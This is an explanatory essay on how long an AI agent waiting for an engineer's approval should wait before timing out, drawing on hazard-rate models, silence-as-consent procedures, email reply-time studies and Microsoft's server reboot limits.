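Suppose an agent can put a database into read-only mode, which causes a loss of 1 per minute until a suspected fault strikes but prevents a loss of 50 when it does. Each minute of delay saves 1 but adds an expected loss of 50 times the fault's hazard rate. The critical rate is again 0.02, but now the agent should switch when the hazard rate rises past it. If the rate is falling, the worst time to switch is when it reaches 0.02, so the agent should either switch immediately or not at all.

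When the hazard is hump-shaped, an agent waiting for approval should consider giving up at the second crossing, after replies have become rare. Khan and Stinchcombe's decision maker facing a gathering storm should instead consider evacuating at the first crossing, before the danger peaks, and otherwise ride it out.

The rule can still hold when the event is unwelcome. In the paper's main application, circumstances have already changed, and the decision maker must choose when to adapt, knowing that they may change back. Every moment of delay is sure to do some harm, but if circumstances change back during the delay, the decision maker avoids adapting for nothing. As with a reply, the best delay is finite only if the hazard of a reversal is falling.

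Suppose an engineer changes a requirement, and the agent can rewrite its code for 50 units of effort. Each minute of working with the old code loses 1 unit, and engineers who have just changed their minds sometimes change them back. The agent should start the rewrite once the hazard of a reversal has dropped to 0.02 per minute. In this example, silence makes the agent more confident that the rewrite will last, whereas in the approval problem it makes a useful reply less likely.

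Khan and Stinchcombe apply this to amendments of the US Constitution. Women's suffrage took 72 years from the Seneca Falls Convention to the Nineteenth Amendment, while Prohibition lasted only 14 years before its repeal. They suggest that a long delay makes more sense when reversing a change would do more harm, and that taking the vote away from people who have it would be especially harmful. The model can't show that 72 years was the right delay, because nobody can measure the hazard of a reversal in public opinion.

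An agent may also need approval for a precaution, and then it faces both kinds of event. Let g(t) be the hazard of a failure that the precaution would prevent, and let D be the loss if the failure comes first. Another minute of waiting is worthwhile, without discounting, only if

h(t)·G > c + g(t)·D.

Suppose the reply rate is a constant 0.1 per minute and a server is running out of memory, with g(t) = 0.0005t and D = 200. The chance of a reply is worth 5 per minute, while waiting loses 1 + 0.1t per minute. These are equal at minute 40, so the agent should restart the server then if no one has replied. If the danger instead starts high and fades, waiting is a net loss at first and a net gain later, so the agent should either act at once or wait without limit.

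## What does an agent learn from silence?

An agent that knows the average reply time should either wait without limit or act at once, which is why a 30-minute timeout was never the best plan in the earlier table of constant reply rates. Suppose instead that the agent thinks the engineer's average reply time is equally likely to be 10 minutes or 100. For the database change, acting at once is worth 45 in either case. Waiting without limit is worth 85 if the average is 10 minutes and −5 if it is 100, so its expected value is 40. The 30-minute timeout is worth 83 and 32 in the same two cases, so its expected value is 57.5, which beats both alternatives.

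The longer the silence lasts, the more likely it is that the agent is waiting for a slow engineer. An engineer who takes 10 minutes on average replies within half an hour 95% of the time. If no reply has come by then, the agent can be about 94% sure that it has the slow engineer, who isn't worth waiting for any longer.

### An unknown reply rate

Suppose the engineer has an 80% chance of being at the desk and a 20% chance of being away. Replies take 5 minutes on average from the desk and 100 minutes when the engineer is away, with constant reply rates of 0.2 and 0.01 per minute. The agent would wait without limit if it knew the engineer was at the desk, and would run the change immediately if it knew the engineer was away.

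An agent that doesn't know can update its belief as it waits. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the engineer is at the desk after t minutes of silence is

w(t) = 0.8·e^(−0.2t) / (0.8·e^(−0.2t) + 0.2·e^(−0.01t)),

and the hazard is the average of the two rates under that belief, 0.2·w(t) + 0.01·(1 − w(t)).

| Minutes of silence | Chance the engineer is at the desk | Reply hazard (per minute) |
|---|---|---|
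| 0 | 80% | 0.162 |
| 5 | 61% | 0.125 |
| 10 | 37% | 0.081 |
| 15 | 19% | 0.046 |
| 20 | 8% | 0.026 |
| 30 | 1% | 0.013 |

The hazard falls to the critical rate of 0.02 after ln(72)/0.19 = 22.5 minutes, when the chance that the engineer is at the desk has dropped to one in nineteen. An agent that times out then averages 78.6, compared with 71 if it waits without limit. An agent that could see whether the engineer was at the desk would average 81, only 2.4 more than with the timeout.

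The same thing happens with any spread of constant rates. If λ is the unknown rate, then

h(t) = E[λ | no reply by t]  and  h′(t) = −Var(λ | no reply by t).

The hazard is the reply rate the agent should currently expect, and it falls during silence at a speed equal to the variance of the agent's belief about that rate. If the agent is certain of the rate, the variance is zero, so the hazard is constant and the all-or-nothing rule applies again.

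A common way to describe uncertainty about a rate is a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(α−1)·e^(−βλ). At a known rate λ, the chance of t minutes of silence is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the gamma distribution gives

S(t) = (β / (β + t))^α,

which is the Lomax distribution, with hazard α/(β + t). Silence simply replaces β with β + t and leaves α alone. The Lomax timeout derived earlier, αG/c − β, is therefore also the best timeout for an agent that faces a constant rate and has a gamma belief about it.

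The agent behaves as if it had already seen α replies in β minutes of waiting. With α = 1.5 and β = 10, it initially expects 0.15 replies per minute and gives up after 65 minutes. With ten times as much experience, 15 replies in 100 minutes, it initially expects the same rate but should wait up to 650 minutes. An agent with a longer record should wait longer because it takes more silence to outweigh that record, though it will almost never have to wait the full 650 minutes.

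Proschan (2000), in *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*, first published in 1963, used this kind of mixture to explain failure records from a fleet of jet airplanes. The pooled records suggested that an air-conditioning system became less likely to fail the longer it had run. Within each airplane, however, the failure rate was constant, and it differed from one airplane to the next. Mi (1998), in *A new explanation of decreasing failure rate of a mixture of exponentials*, explains the pattern without Bayes' rule. Units with high failure rates drop out first, so units with low failure rates make up a growing share of those still running. In the same way, requests sent to quick engineers are the first to drop out of a pool of open requests. Pandey and colleagues found that a falling hazard suited the recovery times of Microsoft's servers as a whole, but was too restrictive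 once they split the servers by hardware and software.

Pooling cases in which the reply rate rises can produce a rate that falls. Say the engineer is equally likely to be on a short break, and will reply within the next 10 minutes, or on a long shift elsewhere, and will reply within the next 10 hours. The reply rate only rises in both cases. But if no reply has come by minute 10, the agent can rule out the short break, and the pooled rate drops from about 0.1 to 0.002 per minute. The agent should stop at minute 10, for an expected value of 63, even though a rising rate never justifies a finite timeout when the agent knows that rate.

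When silence is the agent's only evidence about a single request, the reason the hazard falls makes no difference. The engineer may be losing interest in the request, or the agent may be losing confidence that the engineer is there. The reason starts to matter when other evidence arrives. If the engineer at the desk answers somebody else's question at minute 20, the hazard goes back up to 0.2 and the agent should keep waiting. If the hazard had fallen because the request had sunk to the bottom of a long inbox, that answer would be a much weaker reason to wait.

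### A human who may never answer

Sometimes the slow case is a reply that never comes. Let p be the probability that the engineer will answer at all, and λ the constant rate at which an answer comes if so. The hazard is

h(t) = λ·p·e^(−λt) / (p·e^(−λt) + 1 − p).

Setting this equal to h* gives

τ* = (1/λ) · ln[ p(λ − h*) / ((1 − p)h*) ],

or zero if p·λ is no greater than h*. For a 90% chance of a reply with an average of 10 minutes, the expression in square brackets is 36, and its logarithm divided by 0.1 is also about 36, so the agent should give up after 36 minutes. The plan is worth 76.4. If the engineer were certain to reply eventually, waiting without limit would be worth 85.

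The agent needs a timeout because there is a one-in-ten chance that no answer will come, but a long timeout still does well. A one-hour timeout has a value of 74.9, and a two-hour timeout has a value of 69. The timeout has to reach six hours before the benefit of asking disappears.

The timeout also isn't very sensitive to p when p is high. A 99% chance of a reply lengthens it to an hour, and a 50% chance shortens it to 14 minutes. If the chance is below 20%, the agent should run the change at once.

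As before, the Lomax timeout grows linearly with G/c, but the timeout for an engineer who may never reply grows much more slowly.

| G/c (minutes) | Timeout, 10% chance of no reply (minutes) | Lomax timeout, α = 1.5 and β = 10 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36 | 65 |
| 500 | 61 | 740 |
| 5,000 | 84 | 7,490 |

When the engineer may never reply, the timeout grows only with the logarithm of G/c, and each tenfold increase adds about 23 minutes. The agent gives up when the chance that a reply is still coming drops to h*/λ, which is 20% in the first row and 2% in the second. The odds of a reply halve every 7 minutes, so the chance doesn't take much longer to fall from 20% to 2%. An agent with a gamma belief can instead always explain a long silence by a slower engineer, who is worth waiting for if enough is at stake.

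When the engineer may be either at the desk or away, raising G/c from 50 to 90 lengthens the timeout only from 22.5 to 34 minutes. At 100, even an engineer who is away replies often enough to justify waiting, so the agent waits indefinitely. Three agents with fairly similar timeouts at low stakes can therefore behave very differently at high stakes, depending on whether they take a silent human to be slow or gone.

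### When yes and no take different times

So far, the agent has used silence to learn only about the engineer. It can also learn about the action if the engineer approves sound changes and objects to harmful ones at different speeds.

Suppose the engineer always answers correctly, objects to a harmful change at a constant rate λ_b and approves a sound one at a constant rate λ_g. Let q(t) be the probability of harm after t minutes of silence. By Bayes' rule,

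q(t) / (1 − q(t)) = [q / (1 − q)] · e^(−(λ_b − λ_g)t).

Silence is evidence in favor of the change if objections come faster than approvals, and evidence against it if they come more slowly. If both come at the same rate, the agent learns nothing about the change from silence. The formula for h* assumes equal rates.

Take an agent that would run the change if it stopped now, with an expected value of V_0(t) = (1 − q(t))b − q(t)L. Suppose it waits for another short time dt, and then runs the change unless the engineer has objected. An approval in that time gains nothing, because the agent would have run the change anyway. An objection arrives with probability λ_b·q(t)·dt and prevents a loss of L. The wait loses (r·V_0(t) + c)·dt. Waiting is therefore worthwhile while

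λ_b·q(t)·L > r·V_0(t) + c.

The approval rate enters only through its effect on q(t).

Suppose objections take 5 minutes to arrive on average, approvals take 50, and there is no discounting. The agent should then keep waiting while 0.2 × q(t) × 1,000 > 1, which means until the risk has fallen from 5% to 0.5%. This takes 13 minutes. If no reply has come by then, running the change is worth 94.5. The whole plan of waiting up to 13 minutes and then acting is worth 80.2, compared with 45 for acting at once and 47.3 for waiting for an explicit answer. About 74% of requests reach the timeout without a reply, and one in 270 ends with the agent running a harmful change.

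An agent that overlooked this evidence would do badly. The overall reply hazard starts at 0.029 and never drops below 0.02, so with G fixed at 50 the agent would keep waiting for a reply.

Now swap the speeds, so that approvals average 5 minutes and objections 50.

| Minutes of silence | Risk of harm, objections faster | Value of running the change | Risk of harm, approvals faster | Value of running the change |
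|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 45 | 5% | 45 |
| 5 | 2.1% | 77 | 11% | −26 |
| 10 | 0.9% | 91 | 24% | −166 |
| 20 | 0.1% | 98 | 66% | −624 |
| 30 | 0.02% | 100 | 92% | −913 |

After about 4 minutes, running the change without an answer has a negative expected value, and the fallback switches to dropping it. From then on, only an approval can improve the agent's position, so waiting is worthwhile while

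λ_g·(1 − q(t))·b > c.

This holds until the risk reaches 95%, at about 33 minutes, when the agent should drop the change. This plan is worth 88.9, compared with 63.1 if the agent waited just as long and then ran the change.

An engineer who approves obvious changes from a phone and puts off the doubtful ones is of this second kind. An approval system can encourage this behaviour if approving takes one click but rejecting requires a written reason.

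### What people mean when they say nothing

Silence is also ambiguous when people train software by giving it feedback. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015), people taught a virtual dog to chase rats away by rewarding it, punishing it or doing nothing. The paper's model gives each trainer two probabilities of staying silent, one after a correct action and one after an incorrect action. A trainer who mostly rewards might stay silent after 10% of correct actions and 90% of incorrect ones. Silence from that trainer would raise the risk of the database change from 5% to 32%. Silence from a trainer who mostly punishes, with the two percentages swapped, would lower the risk to 0.6%.

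Among volunteers, 125 of 227 training sessions followed the mostly rewarding pattern and only 6 the mostly punishing one. Paid participants recruited online gave a balance of rewards and punishments in 446 of their 519 sessions, and only 4 sessions were mostly punishing. Balanced feedback was usual whether they were training a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow. Trainers who mostly punished, and whose silence therefore meant approval, were very rare in both groups. Loftin and colleagues warn that assuming the wrong habit can severely degrade learning. Treating silence as uninformative is safer, but the agent then learns nothing from it.

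In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015), 26 volunteers judged the moves of a Pac-Man player and stayed silent 30% of the time. The learning program did better when it counted silence as "good" than when it counted silence as "bad", even for teachers who had been told that it would take silence to mean Pac-Man could have done better. The program may have benefited more from good moves than from any meaning in the silence. The moves in the videos were better than random, and a data set that marked every move "good" also beat one that marked every move "bad". Telling teachers that silence would count as approval made their feedback less useful, with average scores of 447 and 371 on the two boards, against 462 and 413 without such an instruction.

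An agent can infer a person's habit from their past silences. One of Loftin and colleagues' algorithms does this by looking at when a trainer stayed silent about actions that explicit feedback had already shown to be right or wrong. An agent that requests approvals could do the same with old unanswered requests, once it was clear whether the proposed changes were sound.

### A card game played in silence

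In those experiments the learner considered only whether feedback came. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (Yang, Gudavalli and Hu, 2026) studies a task in which the length of the silence is the evidence. The task is a two-player version of *The Mind*, a card game in which the players must lay down all their cards in ascending order without communicating. The cards run from 1 to 100, and each player holds one card on the first level, two on the second, and so on up to ten. Players see only their own cards and those already on the table. If a partner hasn't played yet, their lowest card is probably high.

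The experimenters programmed some partners to reason this way. After each moment of silence, such a partner updates the probability that it holds the lowest card, and it plays when that probability reaches 85%. A partner holding a 30 on the first level starts at 71%, because 70 of the other 99 cards are higher. With the settings in the experiment, it reaches 85% after just under 7 seconds. A simpler partner that learns nothing from silence and waits half a second per card number would wait 15 seconds.

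In the study, five kinds of programmed partner played with 150 people, three agents that operated the game through its screen, and ten language models that received the elapsed time as text. Most players did best with the partners that learned from silence. People's timing also fitted this Bayesian strategy best, except with the simplest partners, where a roughly constant wait fitted better. Most of the larger models were also closest to the Bayesian strategy. Some text-based models were faster and more accurate than the most efficient people, while the screen-based agents could match people's accuracy but took much longer.

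People got better at reading a particular partner. Some of the programmed partners adjusted their pace after every card, including both simple ones, which wait in proportion to the gap between card numbers, and Bayesian ones. Between the first and last thirds of a game with these partners, people's error rate fell from 18.8% to 12.6% with the simple kind and from 14.6% to 10.7% with the Bayesian kind. The partners' own error rates barely changed, so the improvement came mainly from the people. GPT-6 Astra, which made fewer errors to begin with, improved only from 10.0% to 7.2% with Bayesian partners and hardly at all with the others. An agent that asks the same engineer every day needs to adjust in the same way, because what ten minutes of silence means depends on the engineer's usual speed.

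Yang and colleagues also varied how often they asked the text-based models whether to play or wait. The models' waiting times changed as a result, as if the models were partly counting their decisions to wait rather than the seconds. The effect was weaker in larger models. An agent that checks for a reply every ten seconds might therefore give up sooner than one that checks every minute, unless ordinary code tracks the time.

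It is easier to infer something from silence in the game than in an approval queue, because both players are certain to be present, want the same outcome and know that their timing carries information. An engineer who hasn't opened a message may want the same outcome as the agent, but may be away and doesn't know that the delay carries information.

### Silence as consent

Some institutions have rules that treat silence as consent. *Step-by-Step process for consideration of draft decisions/resolutions* (2020) sets out how the UN General Assembly could adopt drafts while the pandemic prevented meetings. The Assembly's president sends a draft to all member states with a deadline at least 72 hours away. If no state objects by then, the Assembly has adopted the draft. A single objection sends it back for consultation. The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many open-source software projects,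 has a similar rule called lazy consensus, under which a contributor can announce a change and make it after three days if nobody objects.

An agent could likewise announce that it will run the change at a set time unless the engineer objects. No approvals will come, so λ_g is zero. Suppose the engineer objects to a harmful change after 5 minutes on average, but only if they read the notice.

| Chance the engineer reads the notice | Best deadline (minutes) | Risk of harm at the deadline | Risk after unlimited silence | Value of the plan |
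|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 | 0.5% | 0% | 78.8 |
| 80% | 11 | 1.5% | 1.0% | 69.8 |
| 50% | 8 | 3.1% | 2.6% | 57.1 |

A longer deadline gives slow readers time to reply, but it doesn't help with people who never read the notice. If the notice has an 80% chance of being read, silence can't reduce the risk below about 1%, however long it lasts.

Running the change has a positive expected value only if the risk is below b/(b + L), so a larger loss L requires a lower risk. With L = 5,000, the limit is about 2%, and an agent on its own should drop the change. If the engineer is sure to read the notice, however, 20 minutes of silence justify running the change, and the plan is worth 71. If the chance of reading is 50%, no amount of silence is enough. With L = 10,000, the limit falls just below 1%, and even an 80% chance of reading is too low.

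Much of the procedure around these rules helps ensure that recipients read the notice. Apache OpenOffice, one of the foundation's projects, chose 72 hours to allow for time zones and contributors' other commitments, and advises a longer period around weekends. The UN General Assembly has to state the exact deadline and normally supplies the draft in all its official languages. The OSCE, a security organisation of 57 states, goes further by requiring its members to agree by consensus to use the silence procedure before silence can count as agreement.

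Even a careful reader may keep quiet about an objection. NATO adopts proposals when no member objects by a deadline. Michel's *NATO Decisionmaking* describes how the Greek government let the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo go ahead in this way, although polls showed some 95% of the Greek public opposed intervention. Greece didn't take part in the combat, and Michel thinks it would probably have had to vote no if NATO had required a show of hands. Its silence would therefore have been poor evidence that it thought the campaign wise.

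The Congressional Research Service's *NATO's Decision-Making Procedure* (2004) suggests that the procedure works best when a government would be alone in objecting and wants to avoid isolation. When France, Germany and Belgium all opposed planning for the defence of Turkey in 2003, they objected before the deadline. So λ_b depends on how uncomfortable it is to object, and an engineer who would be the only one holding up a popular project might have a low λ_b. Under Apache OpenOffice's rules, agreeing takes no effort but objecting means proposing an alternative, which the project considers an advantage because it discourages idle objections. This also makes silence weaker evidence of agreement, because some people with real doubts won't have an alternative ready.

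Apache's projects limit the harm from a mistaken inference in other ways. Apache OpenOffice expects anyone who relies on lazy consensus to be ready to undo their work, which its version-control system makes easy. The Apache Software Foundation's *How Apache Projects Use Consensus* mentions projects whose members make routine changes immediately and back them out if someone objects. When L is that small, it is hardly worth waiting for a reply before making the change. But the Apache Software Foundation doesn't allow lazy consensus for code changes in projects that require review first, and a new release needs at least three explicit votes in favour, however long everyone else stays silent.

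## How long do people take to reply, and can an agent learn this from its own records?

The engineers in the examples so far are invented. Much of the evidence on how long real people take to reply comes from email. In *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload*, Kooti, Aiello and colleagues (2015) found that half of the replies between Yahoo Mail users arrived within 47 minutes and more than 90% within a day. The most common delay was two minutes, but the average was 1,157 minutes, or about 19 hours, because a few replies took extremely long.

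The study covers 16 billion emails and about 2 million people. Its reply times come from a subset of 187 million emails between 1.3 million pairs of users, each of whom had replied to the other at least five times. These times cover only messages that got a reply.

A constant reply rate can't produce these figures. To give a median of 47 minutes, the rate would have to be ln 2 / 47 = 0.0147 per minute. Then 90% of replies would arrive within 156 minutes, and fewer than one in a billion would take longer than a day.

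Kooti and colleagues also report that about a third of replies came within 15 minutes and another third between 15 and 164 minutes. These figures and the median are enough for a rough estimate of the hazard. The last column of the table shows how the estimate would change if half of all messages never got an answer.

| Minutes since the message | Replies still to come at the end | Average hazard per minute, all messages answered | Average hazard per minute, half never answered |
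|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 66.5% | 0.027 | 0.012 |
| 15–47 | 50% | 0.0089 | 0.0033 |
| 47–164 | 33.4% | 0.0034 | 0.0010 |
| 164–1,440 | about 10% | 0.00095 | 0.00015 |

If every message gets an answer, the hazard drops below the database change's critical rate of 0.02 within about the first 15 minutes. Leaving out unanswered messages overstates the hazard, and the error grows as the silence lengthens, from a factor of about two in the first row to about six in the last.

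### Messages that never get an answer

On days when Yahoo users received few emails, they replied to about 25% of them. On days with about 100 emails, they replied to less than 5%. These counts include advertising and spam, but the share also fell when Kooti and colleagues counted only emails from contacts. Replies sent on busy days came faster. An agent that recorded only reply times would therefore conclude that an overloaded engineer was the best one to ask.

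Replies to company email also tend to come quickly, but most messages get none. In *Characterizing and Predicting Enterprise Email Reply Behavior*, Yang, Dumais and colleagues examined about 350,000 messages that opened a conversation at a technology company in 2000 and 2001. About 7% got a reply from any recipient. Among messages that a classifier judged to contain a request, 14.8% got a reply, with a median reply time of 81 minutes. An approval request should get a reply more often, since much office email needs no answer and a colleague can also answer in person, but an agent has no reason to assume that nearly all of its requests will get one.

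The recipients' and sender's past behaviour best predicted whether a message would get a reply, and when it was sent best predicted how soon. The median reply time was under an hour for messages sent in the morning or afternoon and over seven hours for those sent in the evening or at night. Messages sent on a Saturday took about 30 times as long to get a reply as those sent on a weekday. For the Yahoo users, who had a longer history with each other, the best single predictor of how long the next reply would take was the replier's own median reply time.

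At the company, messages to three to five people were the most likely to get a reply, at about 10%, and that share fell with longer recipient lists. The median wait rose from 44 minutes with one recipient to 95 with eight. If the recipients' individual reply rates had simply added up, the wait would have fallen.

All of these messages were from people to other people. An agent's request might arrive as a notification with an approve button, which should shorten the wait, though an engineer who gets fifty a day may start to ignore them. Reply times may also depend heavily on the device. In the Yahoo data, the median was 28 minutes for replies sent from phones and 62 minutes for those sent from desktop computers.

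### Ten times the average

Reply times outside Yahoo have a long tail too. Kalman, Ravid and colleagues (2006), in *Pauses and Response Latencies*, compared emails by employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company, with posts in university course forums and answers on a paid question site run by Google. In all three, at least 80% of replies came within the average delay, and at most 3% took more than ten times the average. If replies came at a constant rate, 63% would come within the average delay and only about one in 22,000 would take more than ten times the average. These figures, too, leave out messages that nobody answered.

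Pooling quick and slow people can produce a long tail even if each person replies at a constant rate, as the section on silence explains, but it can't fully explain the long tail here. Of the 74 Enron employees with more than 50 recorded replies, 70 sent at least 70% of them within their own average reply time. This suggests that individual employees' reply rates varied too, perhaps because some emails were harder than others or arrived at night.

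In *Online Pauses and Silence*, Kalman and Rafaeli discuss a proposal to count a pause as silence once it exceeds ten times the average delay, which was 12 days for the Enron emails. Used as a timeout, this rule would ignore how much a reply is worth. The number of Enron replies was roughly proportional to 1/t², where t is the delay, which implies a hazard of about 1/t, or 0.09 per day after 12 days. Waiting that long makes sense only if a reply is worth at least 11 or 12 days of delay, and a reply about the database change is worth 50 minutes.

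The average may also be unstable. In the forums and on the question site, reply counts fell more slowly than the inverse square of the delay. If that pattern continued indefinitely, the true average would be infinite, and the measured average would keep growing as the records got longer.

### Priorities, habits and the clock

Researchers disagree about what causes the long tail, and their explanations imply different hazards. The best-known comes from Barabási (2005), *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics*. In this model, a person has a short list of tasks, each with a random priority. At each step, the person does the highest-priority task with probability p and otherwise picks one at random, and a new task replaces it. If p is close to 1, most tasks get done immediately, but low-priority ones wait while more urgent tasks keep arriving. The number of tasks that wait for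 a time t is then proportional to 1/t, a power law. If the person instead takes tasks in order of arrival or at random, long waits are exponentially rare.

Barabási found the same 1/t pattern in one user's reply times, in email records from a European university. The pattern can't continue forever, because the probabilities would add up to more than 1. In the model, it eventually gives way to an exponential cut-off, so the hazard falls and then levels off. With two tasks on the list, an unimportant one gets done only if the person picks at random and happens to choose it, which has a probability of (1 − p)/2 per step, or one in 200 at p = 0.99. At ten minutes per task, the hazard levels off at 0.0005 per minute, far too low to justify waiting without limit for the database change.

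An older version of the queue lets the list grow. Karsai and Jo (2024) explain in *Measuring and Modeling Bursty Human Phenomena* that when tasks arrive ρ times as fast as the person can do them, with ρ > 1, a share 1 − 1/ρ stays on the list forever. An engineer who gets five requests for every four they can handle leaves one in five unanswered. This fits the falling share of replies among busy Yahoo users, and it makes the agent's optimal timeout finite even if the replies that do come are quick.

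*Comment on The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* soon challenged the 1/t power law, calling it an artefact of the analysis and proposing a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the reply time follows a bell curve. In a fuller analysis, *Log-normal statistics in e-mail communication patterns*, Stouffer, Malmgren and Amaral tested both distributions on 724 users from the same university and found overwhelming evidence against the power law. A combination of two log-normal curves fitted best, the larger centred on about an hour and the smaller on about two days.

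A single log-normal hazard is hump-shaped, like the log-logistic one. When two log-normal curves are combined, the hazard can peak twice, and the agent should compare giving up after the first peak with giving up after the second. As Stouffer and colleagues describe the experience behind this, people reply within the day, within a few days, or never.

The records don't show which emails are replies. If Anna writes to Ben and Ben sends her an unrelated email three days later, both sides count this as a reply after three days. Such emails could make up some of the second peak.

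In *Reply to Comment on "The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics"*, Barabási, Goh and Vazquez (2005) accept that a log-normal may fit some users equally well. They point out that both formulas contain the factor 1/t and differ only in the correction to it, which the email records were too short to settle. They also argue that the clock should start when a person sees a message. By that measure, someone who opens a 9:00 email at 11:56 and answers immediately has replied without delay. That may be the right clock for testing a theory of priorities, but an agent loses time from the moment it sends the request.

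A third explanation, which doesn't involve priorities, is that people send email in sessions. In *A Poissonian explanation for heavy tails in e-mail communication*, Malmgren, Stouffer and colleagues (2009) suppose that people start sessions at a rate that depends on the hour and the day of the week, then send further emails at a constant, higher rate until the session ends. The short gaps within sessions and the long gaps overnight and over weekends together produce a distribution that looks like a power law. A statistical test rejected this model for only 1 of 394 users, compared with 344 for the power law.

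The model describes the gaps between the emails a person sends, so it doesn't directly predict when they will answer a particular one. If replies do work this way, the hazard depends on the time of day and on whether the person is in a session, and it can rise again after any length of silence. A fixed timeout in minutes would not adjust to these changes, so the agent would do better to estimate a separate hazard for each hour of the week and to use any sign that the person is at the keyboard.

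Karsai and Jo also describe models based on memory. In one, someone who has been inactive for t steps stays inactive for another with probability (t/(t + 1))^μ. After a long silence, this gives a hazard of about μ/t, the same as for the Lomax distribution. Their review covers queues, memory and daily cycles, but they don't choose among them, and they call the phenomenon "not yet fully understood".

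### How much the shape matters

For moderate stakes, an agent doesn't need to know who is right. The next table uses four curves fitted to the Yahoo data so that half of replies arrive within 47 minutes and 90% within the first day. It gives the best timeout under each curve for three values of G/c, the delay that a reply is worth. The last column uses the log-normal curve again but assumes half of all requests never get an answer.

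| G/c | Lomax | Log-logistic | Log-normal | Weibull | Log-normal, half never answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | 9 min | 8 min | 8 min | 6 min | 2 min |
| 500 minutes | 4.0 h | 4.0 h | 3.8 h | 3.4 h | 0.8 h |
| 5,000 minutes | 43 h | 50 h | 65 h | 118 h | 7 h |

The four curves give nearly the same timeouts in the first two rows. In the third, the longest timeout is almost three times the shortest, because the agent is relying on a part of the curve that the two fitted points barely constrain. The log-normal comes closest to the other known points. It predicts that 67% of replies are still to come at minute 15 and 32% at minute 164, compared with 66.5% and 33.4% in the data.

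The share of requests that never get an answer affects the timeout much more than the choice among these curves. At the highest stakes, accounting for it cuts the log-normal timeout from 65 hours to 7, so an agent should first find out how often people answer its requests at all. The table ignores nights and weekends. Including them would move the longer timeouts to the end of a working day.

### What a timeout hides

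An agent can collect its own data by recording when it asked and when the answer came, but its timeout cuts off the longest waits. If the agent gives up after 20 minutes, it learns only that the reply would have taken longer than that. Statisticians call a reply time cut off in this way a *censored reply time*.

If the agent had always stopped waiting at minute 20 for the 200 requests to the engineer described at the start, it would have 128 replies and 72 censored times. The waiting times would total 2,560 minutes, including 1,440 for the 72 requests that timed out. If the agent assumes a constant reply rate, it could estimate that rate in three ways.

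| Treatment of the 72 timed-out requests | Estimated rate (per minute) | Implied average reply time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 128 / 1,120 = 0.114 | 8.75 |
| Count them as replies at minute 20 | 200 / 2,560 = 0.078 | 12.8 |
| Count their waiting time but no reply | 128 / 2,560 = 0.050 | 20 |

The estimate in the last row is correct. For a request with a critical rate of 0.07, an agent using either of the other two would wait when it should act at once.

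If an agent leaves out timed-out requests, its estimate of the average reply time can never exceed the timeout, however slow the person is, because every remaining reply came before the timeout. With a 30-minute timeout, the estimated reply rate is always above 1/30, or 0.033 per minute. For the database change, the agent would always conclude that waiting is worthwhile, even if the engineer answered only one request in a hundred.

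The general method is to choose the parameters that make the whole record most probable. A reply at time tᵢ contributes the density f(tᵢ), and a request that timed out at xⱼ contributes the probability of hearing nothing until then, S(xⱼ):

L = ∏ f(tᵢ) × ∏ S(xⱼ).

For a constant rate λ, with n replies and a total waiting time W, this is λⁿ·e^(−λW). It is largest at λ = n/W, which is the calculation in the last row. For the Lomax distribution, Pandey and colleagues derive a similar formula. For a given scale β, the best shape is

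α = n / Σ ln(1 + w/β),

where the sum runs over every wait w, whether or not it ended in a reply. A computer then searches for the best β.

The method assumes that, after accounting for the variables in the model, the timeout doesn't depend on how long the reply would have taken. An agent breaks this assumption if it gives up early whenever the engineer's calendar shows a holiday. It then abandons the requests that would have taken longest to get a reply, so its estimate of the reply rate will be too high unless the model includes the calendar.

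Even with the correct likelihood, an agent can't learn from its censored record what happens after the timeout. The engineer's hazard is a steady 0.05 for the first 20 minutes, so a constant rate fits that record very well. An agent that assumed this rate continued would wait without limit, but the hazard drops soon after the record ends at minute 20.

A fitted curve fills the gap with an assumption, and the wrong curve can give a timeout that is far off. In one simulation in *Optimum waiting thresholds*, where the true distribution was Lomax, fitting a Weibull curve gave much longer timeouts and fitting a log-logistic curve gave slightly shorter ones.

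Shortening a timeout is easier to evaluate than lengthening it. An agent that has always used a 40-minute timeout can tell from its records what would have happened at any shorter one, so it can calculate J(30) without fitting a curve. It can't calculate J(60) this way because it has no record of what would have happened after 40 minutes.

The records also have to cover many requests. Between minutes 30 and 40, the estimated hazard of 0.012 is based on six replies. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.004 to 0.026, which includes the critical rate of 0.02, so even after 200 requests the agent can't be sure whether to stop at minute 30 or continue. The two choices differ in value by only about 1.

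### How Microsoft tested its limits

Microsoft's limits for unresponsive servers, described earlier, are a rare case in which engineers fitted such a model, changed the timeout and measured the result. Customers lose the same amount per minute whether the controller, the software that manages the servers, waits or reboots, so a recovery saves exactly the time that a reboot would take. In the notation used here, G/c is the average repair time after an intervention, and the critical rate is

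h* = 1 / (repair time).

The repair time includes more than the reboot, because some reboots fail and the server then goes to a technician. Pandey and colleagues average over all such paths, using the transitions recorded in the past 30 days. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a reboot takes 8 minutes and 5% of reboots lead to another 200 minutes of repairs. The average repair time is then 8 + 0.05 × 200 = 18 minutes, and h* falls from 0.125 to 0.056 per minute. An agent should value its fallback the same way, including the work people have to do when the fallback goes wrong.

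Microsoft's records were censored at the old ten-minute limit, so the team fitted Lomax and log-logistic curves with the likelihood above. The deployed version used the log-logistic curve and calculated a limit for each cluster of several hundred to a thousand servers. The model predicted that moving from ten minutes to the best limit would cut downtime by about 10%.

To test the new limits, the controller chose at random each time, using the new limit in 35% of cases and the old one in the rest, and the team compared the average downtime under each. Simply switching to the new limits would not have been a sufficient test, because if the controller reboots a server at minute 6, nobody can tell whether the server would have recovered at minute 7 or never. Estimating the answer from the fitted curve would have meant testing the model against its own predictions.

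The measured reduction was the 3% mentioned earlier, less than a third of what the model had predicted. Pandey and colleagues still considered the savings significant, but they don't explain the shortfall. The gap is a good reason to distrust an improvement that only a fitted model predicts.

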